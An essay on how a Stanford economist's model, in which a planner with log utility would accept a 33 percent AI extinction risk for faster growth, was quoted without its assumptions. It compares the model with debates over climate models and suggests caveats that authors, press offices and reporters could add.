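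Much of this applies to Jones. He made up the annual risk, yet his table gives the best level of consumption to two decimal places, as 54.60 times today's. If he had just said that a one-in-three risk of extinction seemed fair to him, nobody would have called it a finding. That risk follows from his assumptions, and the equations contain no new information about AI, but a reader who sees only "Stanford economist" and "33 percent" could easily think they do.

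Defenders of the climate models gave two main replies. John Weyant, in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), argued that the models are useful for "if, then" questions, such as how the cost of a policy changes if a technology becomes cheaper. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2017), stressed that American regulators have to compare costs and benefits, so they need some estimate of the damage from carbon. Leaving it out would in practice mean treating the damage as zero.

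Pindyck was not persuaded, and argued in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017) that assigning probabilities to unknown inputs does not create knowledge. He preferred the simpler and more open method of asking experts how likely and how costly very bad outcomes would be.

The argument from regulators' needs does not help Jones's figure, because no agency has to set an official tolerable risk of extinction. Weyant's argument does help, but only when the figure is quoted with its assumptions. Jones's first model also has some of the openness that Pindyck wanted, since anyone with a calculator can change an assumption and see how the answer changes. That is hardly possible with a large climate model. Pindyck is not against simple models of disaster, either. Jones cites two papers on catastrophes that Pindyck wrote with Ian Martin, and credits them with showing how the value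 of a statistical life can be used to judge the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe. Pindyck's criticism therefore seems much stronger against the figure quoted without its assumptions than against the paper.

### The case for a simplified model

Jones explains in his conclusion that he used simple models to study how the answer changes when he sets up the problem differently. He was not aiming for an exact answer. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* attributes some bad science reporting to misunderstandings about a study's purpose, in which scientists offer the study as an exploration and a journalist reports it as established truth.

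The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian gave a general account of such models in *Economic Models* (1978). Economists intend some models to approximate reality, while others are more like caricatures, which deliberately exaggerate or isolate one feature. A caricature can be badly wrong in most respects and still teach something about that feature. Gibbard and Varian thought a caricature's conclusion was more believable if it still held when economists changed the distortions.

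Jones's first model is clearly a caricature, in which decades of growth and danger arrive at once. Its 33 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed annual risk, since halving that risk gives 50 percent and doubling it gives zero. The effect of γ is much more robust. Moving from log utility to γ = 2 sharply reduces the acceptable risk in both of Jones's models and in Growiec and Prettner's, despite their different assumptions, though the reduction is smaller if AI also lengthens lives. The paper therefore gives good reason to believe that γ matters a great deal, but little reason to believe any particular percentage.

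Jones could have made that point by writing only that the results are sensitive to the curvature of utility, but most people would have read past it. One in three is hard to ignore, and it works as an argument against log utility. If a common assumption implies that society should accept that risk of extinction, economists have a reason to doubt the assumption for gambles of this size. In San Francisco, Jones drew that lesson about his own preferences. Readers who never hear about log utility cannot draw it, and are more likely to conclude that something is wrong with Jones.

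So publishing the figure is defensible, but the defence depends on readers seeing the assumption and at least one other result.

### What each writer would have had to add

Jones states the log utility assumption in the same sentence as the one-in-three gamble. He gives the result for a 2 percent annual risk in the next paragraph and the result for γ = 2 a page later, so economists had what they needed. For lay readers, he would have had to explain log utility in plain words, repeat that the 1 percent risk was an assumption, and give the 4 percent figure alongside the 33 percent. He would also have had to mention that the planner cannot make AI safer or wait, which he leaves until the conclusion, 11 pages later.

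The distance between a claim and its caveat matters. Samuel, Williams and Gardner (2015), in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, found that press officers cared whether a caveat was present but less about where it appeared, while journalists have often pointed out that few people read a whole article. Even fewer will read an economics paper to the end. Jones was writing for colleagues and had no duty to make every sentence safe to quote, but he could easily have added a few words to the quoted sentence.

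A press office has less excuse, because it writes for the public and can ask the author to check the text. Stanford's article already gave most of the conditions. It needed one more sentence on how far the figure drops if extra income loses value faster as people get richer, and another saying that the model leaves out the options of making AI safer or delaying it. The Cardiff research suggests that neither sentence would have made journalists less likely to cover the story.

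Campaigners do not owe anyone a neutral summary. Miotti quoted Jones accurately, but the sentence he chose depends on the surrounding text for its meaning. To be fair to lay readers, he needed to add that Jones made up the annual risk, and that the results are much lower for more cautious people and for a more dangerous AI. He could have done so and still objected to economists weighing extinction against economic gains.

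A reporter would have had to add the same results, explain log utility, and make clear that an imaginary planner, not Jones, makes the choice. A reporter without room to explain the assumption should leave out the number. Info San Pedro correctly called the paper a theoretical exercise, but that is true of every model, so readers don't learn what is unusual about this one. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* similarly criticizes stock phrases such as "a single study showed", which can leave results sounding too certain.

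In the health studies, most exaggeration started with universities. In June 2026, the worst changes came later, in the press. Someone at the Financial Times or Info San Pedro cut "with log utility", and Focus.ua presented a planner's choice as Jones's opinion. The people who made those changes are mainly answerable for them, but Jones could most easily have limited the damage, because a plainer sentence would have been harder to shorten misleadingly.

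This version takes 40 words:

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth but a fixed 1 percent yearly extinction risk. Society should then accept a total risk of 33 percent if each doubling of income helps as much as the last, but only 4 percent if each doubling helps half as much.

"Suppose" marks the growth and the danger as assumptions, and "fixed" means that nobody can make the AI safer. This version still leaves out the value of a year of life and the result for a 2 percent annual risk. A writer with room for a few more words should add the 2 percent result first, because it shows that even people with log utility would sometimes refuse.
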